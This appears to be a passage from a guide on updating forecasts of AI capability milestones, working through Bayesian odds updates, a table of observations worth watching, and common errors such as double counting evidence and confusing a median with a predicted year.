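new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the milestone is near ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

A 43% probability that the milestone will be reached by the end of 2030 is odds of 43 to 57, or about 0.75. Suppose an outside laboratory gives an agent 30 unseen problems, and the agent solves at least 20. Suppose also that the forecaster thinks this result had a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if the milestone will be reached by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance otherwise. Because 60% is three times 20%, the result triples the odds to 2.26, which is a probability of 69%.

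She should write down both chances before seeing the result, because afterwards almost any result can look expected. The same chances determine how much she should lower her forecast if the agent falls short. In that case the ratio is 40% to 80%, and her forecast drops to 27%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, 69% and 27% average to her current forecast of 43%, so she can't expect the trial to raise or lower her forecast on average. If she does expect it to, she should change her forecast now.

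Each year that passes without a milestone is also evidence about when it will arrive. In the distribution above, milestone B has a 7% chance by the end of 2028 and a 43% chance by the end of 2030. If 2028 ends without it and nothing else has changed, its chance by the end of 2030 falls to (43 − 7)/(100 − 7), or 39%.

Another way to update is to write a detailed scenario and measure how fast events follow it. The AI Futures Project did this with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, and estimated in August 2026 that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. If a scenario puts milestone B four years away and events move at 75% of its speed, the milestone takes 5.3 years. The measurement is imperfect because part of the shortfall in how much AI speeds up research arose from the group lowering its estimate of the starting level.

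A written record of each change also helps. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists when its forecasters revised their estimates and many of their reasons. By mid-2024, Lifland's median for general AI had moved from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035, and he writes that he has forgotten exactly why he made either change.

### Observations worth watching

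Each update in the table starts from 43% and assumes the result is known by the end of 2027. The chances are again only illustrative.

| Encouraging result | Chance if milestone B is near | Chance if it is not | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent solves at least 20 of 30 unseen problems in an independent trial | 60% | 20% | 69% | 27% |
| Outside factories build most designs without revision | 60% | 25% | 64% | 29% |
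| People intervene half as often on problems of the same difficulty | 65% | 40% | 55% | 31% |
| Products designed by AI fail in use no more often than other products | 85% | 60% | 52% | 22% |
| Scores on assembly benchmarks keep rising towards the maximum | 90% | 75% | 48% | 23% |

The independent trial changes the forecast most because it comes closest to the milestone. Its organisers would have to publish every failure, since a developer could otherwise report only the best of several trials.

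An AI whose designs could be manufactured without revision would be a clear advance on OpenAI's voice-controlled device, which needed several rounds of changes. A count of such designs is meaningful only if someone chooses which designs to test before the factory sees them. The number of human interventions is easier to collect from logs, but it can fall just because people give the agent easier tasks or stop checking its work.

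Failures in the field take time to appear, and few products designed by AI have been in use for long. If many of these products pass their bench tests and then leak or corrode within a year, the forecast should move later. It should also move later if scores on assembly benchmarks plateau, because a system that can't put known parts in the right place will not reach milestone B. Rising scores are much weaker evidence for an earlier date, since they may continue even if AI still can't design products that are useful and can be manufactured.

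Informed people will choose different ratios for that last row. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that someone who thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about general AI can expect fast benchmark progress and still forecast a late date for general AI. People who disagree about how much weight benchmarks deserve could reasonably move their forecasts by different amounts when the same score rises.

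### Common errors

**Counting one trend twice.** The AI Futures Project's three methods each set a threshold on the same projected growth in AI capability, so if that projection is wrong, all three dates are wrong. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo nevertheless took some encouragement from the methods giving nearly the same date "independently". The group also acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. In the example here, adding a second forecast of 70% based on the same time horizons would raise an equally weighted average from 38% to 46% without any new evidence. Double counting distorts updating even more. Two results that are each three times likelier if the milestone is near raise a 43% probability to 87% if they are independent, but only to 69% if one repeats the other.

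A forecast should be judged by its original wording, even if people later want to change the milestone. An enthusiast whose favourite system solves 85 problems out of 100 may decide that 85 is close enough, while a sceptic who sees it solve 97 may add that the products also have to sell. Both should open a new forecast for the question they now prefer.

One successful demonstration is enough for milestone A, but it should move a forecast for milestone B only slightly, because a system can succeed once without being reliable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts a horizon of only hours or days. A company could show a spectacular result every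 month while its system still often failed at tasks that take a person a day.

**Reading a median as a prediction.** Several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its forecast. The group complained that the newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median, which are different quantities. In the illustrative distribution above, the median is early 2032, but the most likely years are 2029 and 2030, with about 18% each. A headline saying that this forecaster "predicts 2032" would name a year in which she gives the milestone less than a 6% chance of arriving.
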